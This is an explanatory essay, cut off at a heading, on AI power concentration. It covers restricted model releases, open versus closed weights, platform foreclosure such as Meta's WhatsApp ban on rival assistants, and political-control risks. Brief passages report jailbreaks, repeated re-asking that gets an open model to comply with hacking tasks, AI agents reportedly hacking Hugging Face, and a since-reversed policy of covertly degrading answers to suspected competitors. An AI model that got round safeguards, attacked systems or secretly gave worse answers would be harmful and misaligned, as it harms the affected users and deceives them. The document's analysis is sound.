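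Two laboratories that agree to delay a model may be breaking antitrust law, but if they merge, the combined company can delay any model it chooses. Antitrust authorities could block the merger. If they allowed it, the merger would reduce racing but increase concentration, whereas an agreement might have reduced racing without increasing concentration.

Developers would also have trouble checking that rivals were keeping an agreement, because they would need to know how far along the others were, and antitrust officials don't like competitors exchanging that kind of information. In the race model, this knowledge can also make the race more dangerous if the agreement collapses. A legal requirement enforced by a government inspector would avoid much of the problem, because companies that obey the same law aren't colluding and the inspector can keep their secrets.

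### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

A company can also hold back a model on its own. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had reached five million times without catching the problem. Mythos Preview could also write attacks that used the flaws it found. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to take complete control of a machine.

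Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start, so it gave them access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included the three largest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Apple, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, were also launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

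Anthropic chose the organisations, though it was also talking to American officials. The choices were sensible in that these organisations are responsible for much of the world's software. But Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with security companies that Anthropic may have left out. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this work. In October, it moved the Glasswing members into an expanded version of its own Cyber Verification Program, where security teams apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access.

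Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that roughly 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose software was so widely used that a successful attack could be catastrophic.

However, Anthropic said that the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools. It had selected about 200, or at most about one in a thousand of them.

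In the same June announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to develop" safeguards strong enough for a general release. But within ten days it had released Claude Fable 5, a public model meant to offer Mythos-level abilities with safeguards against misuse.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, saying it had to do so to be sure of complying. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It understood that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models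 could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent legal process.

The government later allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and Anthropic has kept the two-level system since then. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current public model, Fable 5.2, and the restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, and vetted organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

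Both sides can cite this episode. It shows that a government can recall a closed model within hours, which is what those who favour restriction want to be able to do. But it also shows that a government can send one letter, with no detailed explanation, and take away a product that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people had.

Restraint by one company also has limited effect when its rivals are close behind. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes some of the largest jumps in this ability that AISI had ever seen, made in April 2026 by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was publicly available by June. The head start was still useful, since the partners found thousands of flaws, but Anthropic couldn't decide how long it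 would last.

### Safety as error correction

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, disputes the idea that AI is safer in fewer hands. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. He argues that this is a reason to have more researchers working on the danger, because safety comes from "error correction" rather than secrecy. He says medicine and aviation improved because talented people could challenge assumptions openly and find mistakes. He also thinks companies that control access start to behave like governments, and cites an Anthropic policy, since reversed, of quietly degrading answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems.

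Konwinski proposes a research commons rather than openness at all costs. Scientists from many institutions would share enough computing power to work at the frontier, and would have access to the most capable existing models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. His precedent is the internet, where Vint Cerf's work on open protocols and Tim Berners-Lee's design for the web let people build things without a telephone company's permission. He admits that even a well-funded commons couldn't match the budgets of the largest laboratories, but he hopes scarcity would lead researchers to methods the laboratories overlook.

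The most useful part of the commons for safety would probably be access to other people's models. A researcher who wants to find a fault in Mythos 5.2 needs to examine Mythos 5.2, because a cheaper model trained elsewhere will have different faults. Money alone wouldn't secure that access, because Anthropic would have to agree to it or a government would have to require it.

Aviation also supports the case for outside inspection more than the case for many builders. Boeing and Airbus make most large airliners. Flying became very safe partly because public investigators examine crashes and publish what went wrong, and because regulators can ground an aircraft. This suggests that a few AI developers could be reasonably safe if outsiders had real access to their models and their failures.

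Outside testers currently depend heavily on the companies for access. Anthropic says the US government, AISI and several private groups spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before its release. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, a post by the blogger pgasawa, argues that such testing isn't enough because the laboratories still decide who may test, what testers may look at and how much they may publish.

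Safeguards can also hinder safety testing. When the nonprofit SaferAI tried to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on cyberattack tasks, the model refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The refusals are a good sign for the model's safeguards, but SaferAI couldn't determine what the model could do if someone got past them.

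Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, makes a more political argument. According to Rediff's *Sam Altman on AI Democratization & Power Concerns*, he said in February 2026 that concentrating AI power in one company or country, even in the name of safety, would be "disastrously bad". In August, he worried that a handful of companies or people would control AI and nobody else would have a say in how it affected society, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

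The post *AI centralization and the one ring* gives a reason for this fear that doesn't assume anyone starts out with bad intentions. People usually behave decently in part because they depend on others with roughly equal power. Anyone who no longer needed other people would lose that reason to behave well, including the staff of a well-meaning laboratory.

Altman has an obvious commercial interest in presenting OpenAI as the company that spreads AI. He also mostly offers to spread the use of AI rather than control over it. Altman and Pachocki (2026), *Built for broad benefit*, compares AI to electricity reaching an American town in the 1920s. Electricity changed people's lives enormously, but they still depended on whoever ran the power lines. ChatGPT's users similarly depend on OpenAI and have no say over what it builds next.

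### What happens when developers publish the weights

Publishing a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, gives away much more control. AISI lists several benefits. Users can run the model privately, adapt it to their own tasks and pay only for computing. Researchers can do safety work that requires access to the weights. The original developer also can't change or withdraw the copy that a business relies on. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers would therefore have been unaffected on 12 June.

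Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but these are good examples of tools that people couldn't easily rent from a large company. Neither needs the most capable models, though, so a government could restrict frontier models without affecting them.

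Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). The dispute is about models that have such capabilities.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the model, monitor its use or ban an abusive customer. Users can often train away the model's refusals, and they may not need to. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but that asking again a few times got it to comply. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks.

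The American government's testing centre, CAISI, assessed GLM-5.2 slightly more favourably. It found that the model would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but that it may have been harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. Someone running a model has good reason to keep safeguards against hijacking, which protect them, but may not keep safeguards against misuse if they want to misuse the model themselves.

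Closed models have serious weaknesses too. The Next Web reported that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in models from xAI and Google. These jailbreaks defeat a model's safeguards very broadly. But xAI and Google can repair their models, whereas Z.ai can't repair the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

### How long a restriction lasts

The value of keeping a closed model restricted depends on how soon an open one can do the same things. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the same score on a broad index of capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights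 came out on 4 November, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

How far open models lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a trend in one index and got a gap of zero on 3 December 2026, the day on which Raschka measured a gap of three months. Dborin himself doubted the forecast. The average gap over 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months since 2024.

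Hacking ability matters more for misuse than the overall score. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and in simulated networks. One was a corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated corporate network, it got as far as a closed model from just under seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. No one was defending the simulated networks, so these results don't show that the models could break into a well-protected company.

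In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3. Raschka's three-month figure is therefore probably too low for judging how long a restriction on hacking tools would last. All these comparisons use publicly available models, and a laboratory may have had a stronger one in private for some time.

People who favour open weights can argue that a restriction lasting half a year isn't worth the power it gives to a few companies. AISI takes the gap more seriously because it gives defenders time to prepare. Half a year is plenty of time to fix a reported flaw, but it is much less useful to a hospital that takes two years to replace its software.

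Repairs can also create a new danger. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's code before the update reaches users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could use those published fixes to write working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Using Mythos to find and fix a Firefox flaw could therefore help an attacker who uses an open-weight model, unless the update reaches users quickly.

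Open models can help defenders too. When OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, the company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Papadatos seems right about hospitals, but Hugging Face's experience is a good reason not to reserve all capable defensive tools for organisations that Anthropic has approved.

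### Whether to restrict open models

American officials faced this choice in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which scored close to the best American models at a much lower price. The administration considered sanctions and a trade blacklist for Chinese developers of open models, but backed off after protests from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Meanwhile, a joint British and American test found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), so a high overall score isn't enough to show that a model is dangerous.

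According to Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, and Anthropic didn't sign. Commercial interests explain a good deal of these positions. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, open or closed, while Anthropic has never released an open-weight model and would lose customers to cheap ones. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that he wanted mandatory safety testing before release for both open and closed models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

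The White House's framework for testing AI models before release is voluntary and explicitly doesn't restrict open models once they are out, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

Testing every model before release is a reasonable compromise, but there is a case for requiring a larger margin of safety for open models. If a closed model passes and someone later finds a dangerous ability, its owner can add a safeguard or withdraw the model. The test is the last chance to stop an open model, because its developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

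Such a rule is also hard to apply to a developer in another country. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes allowing only models that pass into the American market. This would give Moonshot a reason to cooperate, because it wants American customers. But if Moonshot published the weights of a model that failed, a ransomware gang could still download them, and the rule would mainly stop law-abiding American companies from using the model.

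## The case that platform owners use AI to extend their market power

AI companies sometimes have good safety reasons to turn customers away, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos. They also have commercial reasons to turn away customers who compete with them, and outsiders can't always tell which reason is behind a refusal. Critics of the largest technology companies expect commercial refusals to become common, because those companies are building AI into phones, messaging apps and office software that their rivals depend on.

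The Open Markets Institute, a Washington research group that campaigns against monopolies, has argued for years that platform owners use AI to extend their market power. Its brief *AI and Market Concentration*, by von Thun, Radsch and Nie, warns that anticompetitive practices in AI threaten people's privacy and security as well as competition. The Institute also held an event with AI Now, a research group that studies AI's effects on society. AI Now's *The AI Supply Chain* reports that Alvaro Bedoya, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, said at the event that big technology companies own or control most of what anyone would need to dominate AI, from chips to the user interface.

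AI agents may give these companies a further advantage. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) points out that platform companies already have users, along with records of how those users work, which are useful for training agents. Many people will also find it convenient to take an agent from a company they already use. If a newcomer succeeds anyway, a platform company can buy it or obstruct it.

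The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, is more cautious. It notes that language models have become cheaper and that developers have repeatedly challenged each other for the technical lead, but it still sees real structural risks to competition.

### How an owner can shut out a rival

Suppose a start-up makes an AI assistant that people use inside a popular messaging app, and the app's owner has its own assistant.

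The owner's simplest option is to refuse access, which stops the start-up's assistant from working in the app, however good it is. Refusal is at least easy to notice. In *AI Neutrality*, a proposal from Vanderbilt University, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) also worry about throttling, where the owner quietly gives a rival slower or worse service. If the start-up's answers take four seconds instead of one, it may lose users without finding out why.

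The owner can also let the start-up in but charge it too much. A fee of 3 euros per user will shut out a company that earns 2 euros per user. The owner may charge its own assistant the same fee on paper, but that money stays inside the company. Competition authorities therefore often ask whether the owner's product would still be profitable if it really had to pay what its rivals pay.

A third method is for the owner to favour its own assistant, for example by giving it a button at the top of the screen while users have to search for the others. Competition lawyers call this self-preferencing. In 2021, an EU court upheld a finding that Google had displayed rival price-comparison services less favourably than its own. An owner may also favour a company it has invested in. Ramzanali and Rajan cite Harvey, which makes legal software using OpenAI's models and has received money from OpenAI's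 start-up fund. This gives OpenAI a reason to treat Harvey better than other legal-software start-ups, though Ramzanali and Rajan don't report that it has done so.

Tying means making customers take one product to get another. If a company sells its word processor only with an AI assistant included, everyone who buys the word processor also pays for the assistant. They have less reason to buy a rival's assistant, even a better one. Some bundles are harmless, such as a word processor with a spell checker, which few people would want to buy separately.

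A company that sells a model to developers can start competing with them. Cursor built its coding app largely on Anthropic's models, and in February 2025 Anthropic launched its own coding agent, Claude Code. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together held more than 70 percent of the market, in roughly equal shares. The launch isn't foreclosure by itself, since it gave programmers another good product. The danger is that Anthropic also sets the price and quality of the models Cursor needs.

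### When foreclosure pays

An owner that shuts out a rival gives up whatever the rival was paying for access, but wins over some of the rival's users. Let d be the share of excluded users who switch to the owner's product, m the owner's profit on each of them, and f the access fee it gives up per excluded user. Foreclosure pays if

d × m > f

If 40 percent of the users switch and the owner makes 10 euros on each, it gains 4 euros per excluded user, which is more than a fee of 3 euros, so foreclosure is more profitable. If only 25 percent switch, the owner gains 2.50 euros and would do better to keep the rival as a customer.

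Some people may also leave the platform because it has dropped their favourite assistant. If 6 percent of the excluded users leave, and each was worth 20 euros to the platform, the owner loses another 1.20 euros per excluded user. Its total loss is then 4.20 euros per excluded user, and foreclosure is no longer profitable.

In a well-known objection to such theories, economists associated with the University of Chicago argue that a platform owner can gain more by charging a rival for access than by driving it out of business. If the rival earns 8 euros per user, the owner could charge almost 8 euros per user for access, about twice what it would gain by shutting the rival out.

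This is a good objection if the owner can charge whatever it likes and the rival will never be more than a customer. It is weaker if a law or an earlier promise keeps the fee down, or if the rival might one day replace the platform. An assistant that reads and sends messages for its user could eventually make the messaging app much less important. If preventing that is worth another 5 euros per user, foreclosure brings in 9 euros per user, which is more than the rival could pay.

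### Meta's ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp

The clearest real example so far comes from Meta's WhatsApp. Businesses connect their systems to it through the WhatsApp for Business API, for example to send order notifications. Until October 2025, Meta's terms didn't restrict general-purpose AI assistants. WhatsApp users could talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke, and the companies behind them paid nothing for access.

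On 15 October 2025, Meta changed the terms to ban all such assistants except its own, Meta AI. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026.

Italy's competition regulators were the first to examine Meta's AI policies for WhatsApp, according to Bloomberg (2026). The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, opened an investigation in December 2025 and later extended it to Italy. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* describes the Commission as slower than several national authorities to take emergency action, largely because the legal threshold seems hard to meet.

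The Commission sent Meta formal objections on 9 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued Statement of Objections regarding interim measures against Meta*. On 4 March, Meta let rival assistants back into WhatsApp for a fee. Teresa Ribera, who is in charge of competition policy at the Commission, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. She argued in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that Meta expected to use WhatsApp's reach to benefit its own assistant and shut out rivals.

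On 9 June 2026, the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the old WhatsApp terms, including free access. According to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), it can issue such an interim order before it finishes deciding whether a company broke the law, but only if it finds an infringement "at first sight" and there is an urgent need to prevent serious and irreparable harm to competition.

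The Commission found that Meta appeared to have been dominant in consumer messaging apps since at least January 2023, and appeared to be abusing that position by refusing access to infrastructure that it had developed for other companies and previously opened to them.

EU law usually makes a dominant company share its infrastructure only if competitors can't do without it. But in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to let an Italian app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. The court held that this test doesn't apply to a platform that a company built for others to use. The Commission therefore had less to prove against Meta than if WhatsApp had always been closed to other companies.

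The Commission considered the case urgent because newcomers could still challenge the large companies in AI assistants. Ribera said that by the end of a normal investigation the market might already have tipped towards one company, and that the harm could be almost impossible to repair.

The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta breaks it, the Commission can fine the company up to 10 percent of its annual turnover and also impose daily penalties. The Commission had issued only one other order of this kind under its current rules, against the chip company Broadcom in 2019.

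Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal. It complained that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies could now use for free a product that many European businesses pay for, according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). Meta has a point about the price, since carrying millions of conversations costs money and zero isn't obviously the right fee for a company as large as OpenAI. But Meta itself had chosen that price, and the order only preserves the earlier arrangement while the Commission investigates.

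Because rivals had paid nothing for access, Meta lost no fees by banning them, so even a small number of people switching to Meta AI could have made the ban profitable. Meta therefore had a motive to shut out competitors, but it might also have wanted to stop carrying their traffic for free.

The Commission published its full decision on 20 October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that assistants didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that the new fees had restored meaningful access. The first argument is plausible for ChatGPT, which has its own app and more than a billion users, but much less so for a start-up like Luzia or Poke, which would have to persuade people to install an app they have never heard of.

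The main investigation has no legal deadline, and an appeal doesn't automatically suspend an order from the Commission. For now, rival assistants can use WhatsApp without paying, but that free access isn't guaranteed after June 2029. They had already spent nearly five months facing either a ban or a fee that the Commission considers equivalent to one.

### Agents that choose what people buy

The Open Markets Institute expects AI agents to give the companies that own them much more power than a messaging app does. Its study *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) covers personal agents, which shop, book holidays and answer messages for their users. Colville (2026) presents the study's argument in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*.

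Five large technology companies own many products that can feed information to their AI assistants or steer people towards them. The study lists 29 such products for Google, including Android, Chrome, Gmail, Maps, YouTube and Google Pay, and 18 for Microsoft, including Windows, Word, Teams, GitHub and LinkedIn. These totals are a rough guide to each company's reach. They don't measure tying in the legal sense, because the classification includes a category for products that neither promote the assistant nor share data with it. They also count Google's note-taking app the same as Android.

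Colville's economic worry is that the owners of AI agents could charge shops for access to customers. Someone who looks for running shoes on a website might see twenty pairs, while an agent might suggest two or simply buy one. A shop that the agent leaves out loses the sale, and the customer may never learn that it existed, so the shop has a good reason to pay the agent's owner a commission. If two or three agents handle most purchases, the shop may have to pay whatever their owners ask. Owners could also sell the agent's top recommendation, so that the user gets the shoes whose maker paid the most.

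An agent also has a lot of information about its user, including what they have paid before and how badly they need something. A seller with that information could charge each customer close to the most they would pay. Colville thinks a platform's owner could gain political influence in a similar way, because people already ask assistants about the news and the owner can affect what they are told. If people rely on an agent to reach essential services, its owner could threaten to cut them off.

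These are predictions about what owners would do if people couldn't easily leave. Colville accepts that the risks are lower when users can change agents, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents since the middle of 2026. France's competition authority has also looked at how a market of competing chatbots could turn into a gateway, but PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* notes that the authority's opinion is advisory and doesn't accuse any company of breaking the law.

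Meta's agent, Muse, is a useful test of the Institute's argument. Google owns the email, calendar and phone software that a personal agent needs most, yet Siegler (2026) argues in *Why Didn't Google Build Muse?* that Meta shipped the assistant Google should have built long ago. Owning the right products evidently didn't make Google the first to use them well. But Siegler also points out that Muse would be far less useful without its connections to Gmail and Google Calendar. If Google cut off those connections, Meta would be in much the same position as the companies that Meta shut out of WhatsApp.

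In *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?*, Bostoen and Krämer distinguish the danger of a platform shutting out agents from the danger of a powerful agent steering customers towards particular sellers. Opening platforms helps prevent agents from being shut out, but it could make steering worse if everyone ends up using the same agent. The European Commission has already ordered Google to open 11 Android features to rival AI services, according to *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026).

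Amazon's lawsuit over Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, shows how safety can become part of such a dispute. Comet can shop on Amazon for its users, and Amazon argues that the browser puts their data at considerable risk. In January 2026, the Open Markets Institute suggested that a neutral body could set security standards for agents, and that Amazon could be required to admit every agent provider, partner or not, on equal terms. Amazon could then justify excluding an agent on safety grounds only if it failed the standard.

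The Open Markets Institute has another proposal. Its *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* describes a report by Sally Hubbard, who wants AI agents that do a human agent's job to carry the same legal duties. A lawyer must act in the client's interest, and Hubbard's proposal would require the same of a software agent that buys airline tickets. Its owner would break the law by taking a hidden payment to choose a more expensive ticket. This would protect users even if there were only one agent to choose from, but someone would have to audit the agent's decisions, because passengers can't see the cheaper tickets it passed over.

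### A neutrality rule for AI models

Developers who build on someone else's model already risk losing access to it. In 2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy the start-up, whose coding agent ran on Claude by default. Anthropic's chief science officer said it "would be odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI, but Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Windsurf also competed with Claude Code.

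Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, after OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. In January 2026, it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor. According to Brookings, Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product, which could include a legal or financial app as well as a rival model. Google and OpenAI have narrower bans, which cover developing competing models.

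Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, thinks this gives developers of AI models too much control. Brookings quotes him as saying it lets them "steer innovation toward their own interests" and limit competitive threats.

Whether a refusal to supply works depends on what else the customer can buy. If Anthropic stopped supplying Cursor, Cursor could switch to GPT or Gemini and keep most of its users. Suppose, as before, that Anthropic makes a profit of 10 euros on each Claude Code user and collects an access fee of 3 euros for each Cursor user. If only 10 percent of Cursor's users moved to Claude Code, Anthropic would gain an average of 1 euro per original Cursor user and lose 3. Cursor could also use an open-weight model, which no supplier can withdraw.

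But only a few companies supply the best closed models. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that has a stake in Anthropic, estimated that at the end of 2025 Anthropic received 40 percent of business spending on models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Those three shares alone put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index at 2,770 or more, which is highly concentrated by American standards. All three companies sell coding products, so a coding start-up that buys a model from any of them is buying from a competitor.

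Ramzanali and Rajan add that even a short lead can be harmful. They describe a possible "serial monopoly", in which companies take turns being far enough ahead to exploit their customers. A start-up that loses access to the best model for six months may not survive until another company takes the lead.

Their remedy is a neutrality rule under which a company that sells access to a model couldn't discriminate unreasonably among similar customers on price, speed or quality. Its own products would count as customers. The idea comes from net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider shouldn't slow down some websites to help others. Anthropic could still offer a discount for large orders, but it would have to offer Cursor the same discount as any similar customer. It also couldn't reserve a faster version of the model for Claude Code without a good reason.

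The rule would allow for safety measures. Ramzanali and Rajan accept that a company may refuse to serve terrorists or slow down spammers. Anthropic could presumably keep restricting Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations if it applied the same standards to security companies it worked with and to their rivals. It would be harder to decide whether Anthropic must sell Claude to OpenAI, which might use Claude's answers to train its own models.

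Enforcement would also be difficult. Anthropic doesn't pay a market price for the Claude usage in Claude Code, so a regulator would have to work out what Anthropic is in effect charging itself. A customer can easily measure slow answers, but it is hard to prove that answers are slightly worse because a model's answers vary anyway.

Brookings prefers this rule to banning model developers from selling applications, because the developers have skills that make those applications better. It doesn't expect Congress to pass such a rule soon. Existing American law probably won't fill the gap, because the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that even a monopolist generally has no duty to help its competitors. The court left some room for exceptions, particularly when a company ends an arrangement it entered voluntarily.

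### What a bust could do

Competition among model developers depends on continued investment. Brookings cites J.P. Morgan's estimate that AI products would have to bring in another $650 billion a year to give investors a 10 percent return on a projected $5 trillion of spending. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that if the boom ends as the American railway boom did, dominant companies could absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

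A financial downturn could leave fewer companies in control of data centres and AI laboratories, as happened with American railways after the panic of 1893. Many railways went bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined their still-useful tracks into a few large systems. Google and Microsoft could cover losses from a bad year in AI with profits from advertising or office software, whereas a company that sells only AI would have to find new funding or a buyer.

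Competition authorities could block such a purchase, but they would be deciding under pressure. If a laboratory would otherwise close and lose its researchers, selling it to Google may look less harmful. Wheeler's warning is therefore a good argument for deciding in advance which mergers to allow, though it isn't evidence of how likely a bust is.

### Whether AI will displace the incumbents

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research group sceptical of much regulation of technology companies, thinks the critics have misjudged how AI will affect platforms. Its paper *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* argues that AI may end the dominance of today's platforms instead of strengthening it.

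Part of the argument is that chatbots depend less than messaging apps on network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. WhatsApp is of little use to someone whose friends all use another app, but Claude works just as well for someone whose friends have never tried it. ICLE also argues that data is becoming less scarce and that partnerships have given newcomers the computing power they need. Its best evidence is the success of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would probably never have become so large if Google and Meta could simply have carried their dominance over into AI.

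That argument is strong against the claim that incumbents are bound to win, but weaker against the complaint about WhatsApp, because even an excellent assistant can lose access to an app that its users open every day. ICLE itself accepts that incumbents still control important inputs and routes to customers.

ICLE's more practical concern is with the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that imposes special duties on gatekeepers. Nearly all those duties came from earlier competition cases against particular technology companies. The law also applies only to listed types of service, such as search engines, browsers and virtual assistants. A company that sells only a standalone AI product can't become a gatekeeper unless that product fits one of those types, however many people use it.

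Rules like this could backfire if they made Gemini worse, because that could protect the chatbot market leader, ChatGPT, from its strongest challenger. Requiring Google to share Android's features is less likely to have this effect, because Gemini can still use them.

Bostoen and Krämer are more optimistic about the Digital Markets Act and call it surprisingly well suited to AI agents in the near term. ICLE would prefer a new framework for AI, and warns against imposing detailed duties before the market has settled. It adds that ordinary competition law is slower but adapts more easily to new products. The WhatsApp case supports both points. The Commission used ordinary competition law to deal with a problem that hardly existed a few years earlier, but it took almost eight months to do so after Meta changed its terms.

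## The case that an AI company could gain political control

A company that shuts rivals out of a messaging app still has to obey the law and depends on thousands of employees who could resign or talk to a journalist. Some researchers think advanced AI could free a company from both limits. They worry about extreme power concentration, in which a very small group holds decisive and unchecked power over everyone else. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, add that the group must be so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse its position. By that standard, a very rich company with the support of half of Congress would not qualify if a later Congress could still break it up.

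Rose Hadshar, who works at the research group Forethought, makes the argument at length in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an article for people choosing a career.

### Why powerful people have needed everyone else

Hadshar starts from the fact that large undertakings need many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. These people limit what their leaders can do, because they have to find the work acceptable enough to keep turning up. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers and officials to go along with it. Stead and Hobbs point out that company leaders have similarly had to rely on boards and senior executives.

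AI workers would remove this limit if they could do the same jobs and obeyed whoever directed them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described labour as something valuable that nobody can seize. A government can lock people up, but it can't take their ability to work and use it without them. If AI could do everything of economic value, most people would lose the leverage this gives them. The rich could also turn money into labour much more easily. Someone who wants another 100,000 engineers today has to find, train and coordinate them, whereas an AI company could copy one good AI engineer as many times as its chips allowed.

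Governments might have less reason to look after the public if AI companies paid most of the tax. At the moment, healthy and educated workers pay taxes, so a government that neglects them loses money. A government funded mainly by AI companies could ignore its voters without losing much revenue, but would risk losing a lot if it upset the companies. There might still be elections, but they would have less influence on what the government did.

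All this is a prediction about future AI. Hadshar says that if AI stopped improving, she would expect some companies to have a lot of influence, but within the historical range. AI would also have to take over the jobs needed to seize power, and a system that writes software doesn't replace a soldier. Hadshar responds that a coup may not need many soldiers. A few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

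But automation concentrates power only if a few people have much better AI than others, or much more of it. If everyone had equally good AI workers, everyone could do more and nobody would gain an advantage.

### How a few months' lead could become decisive

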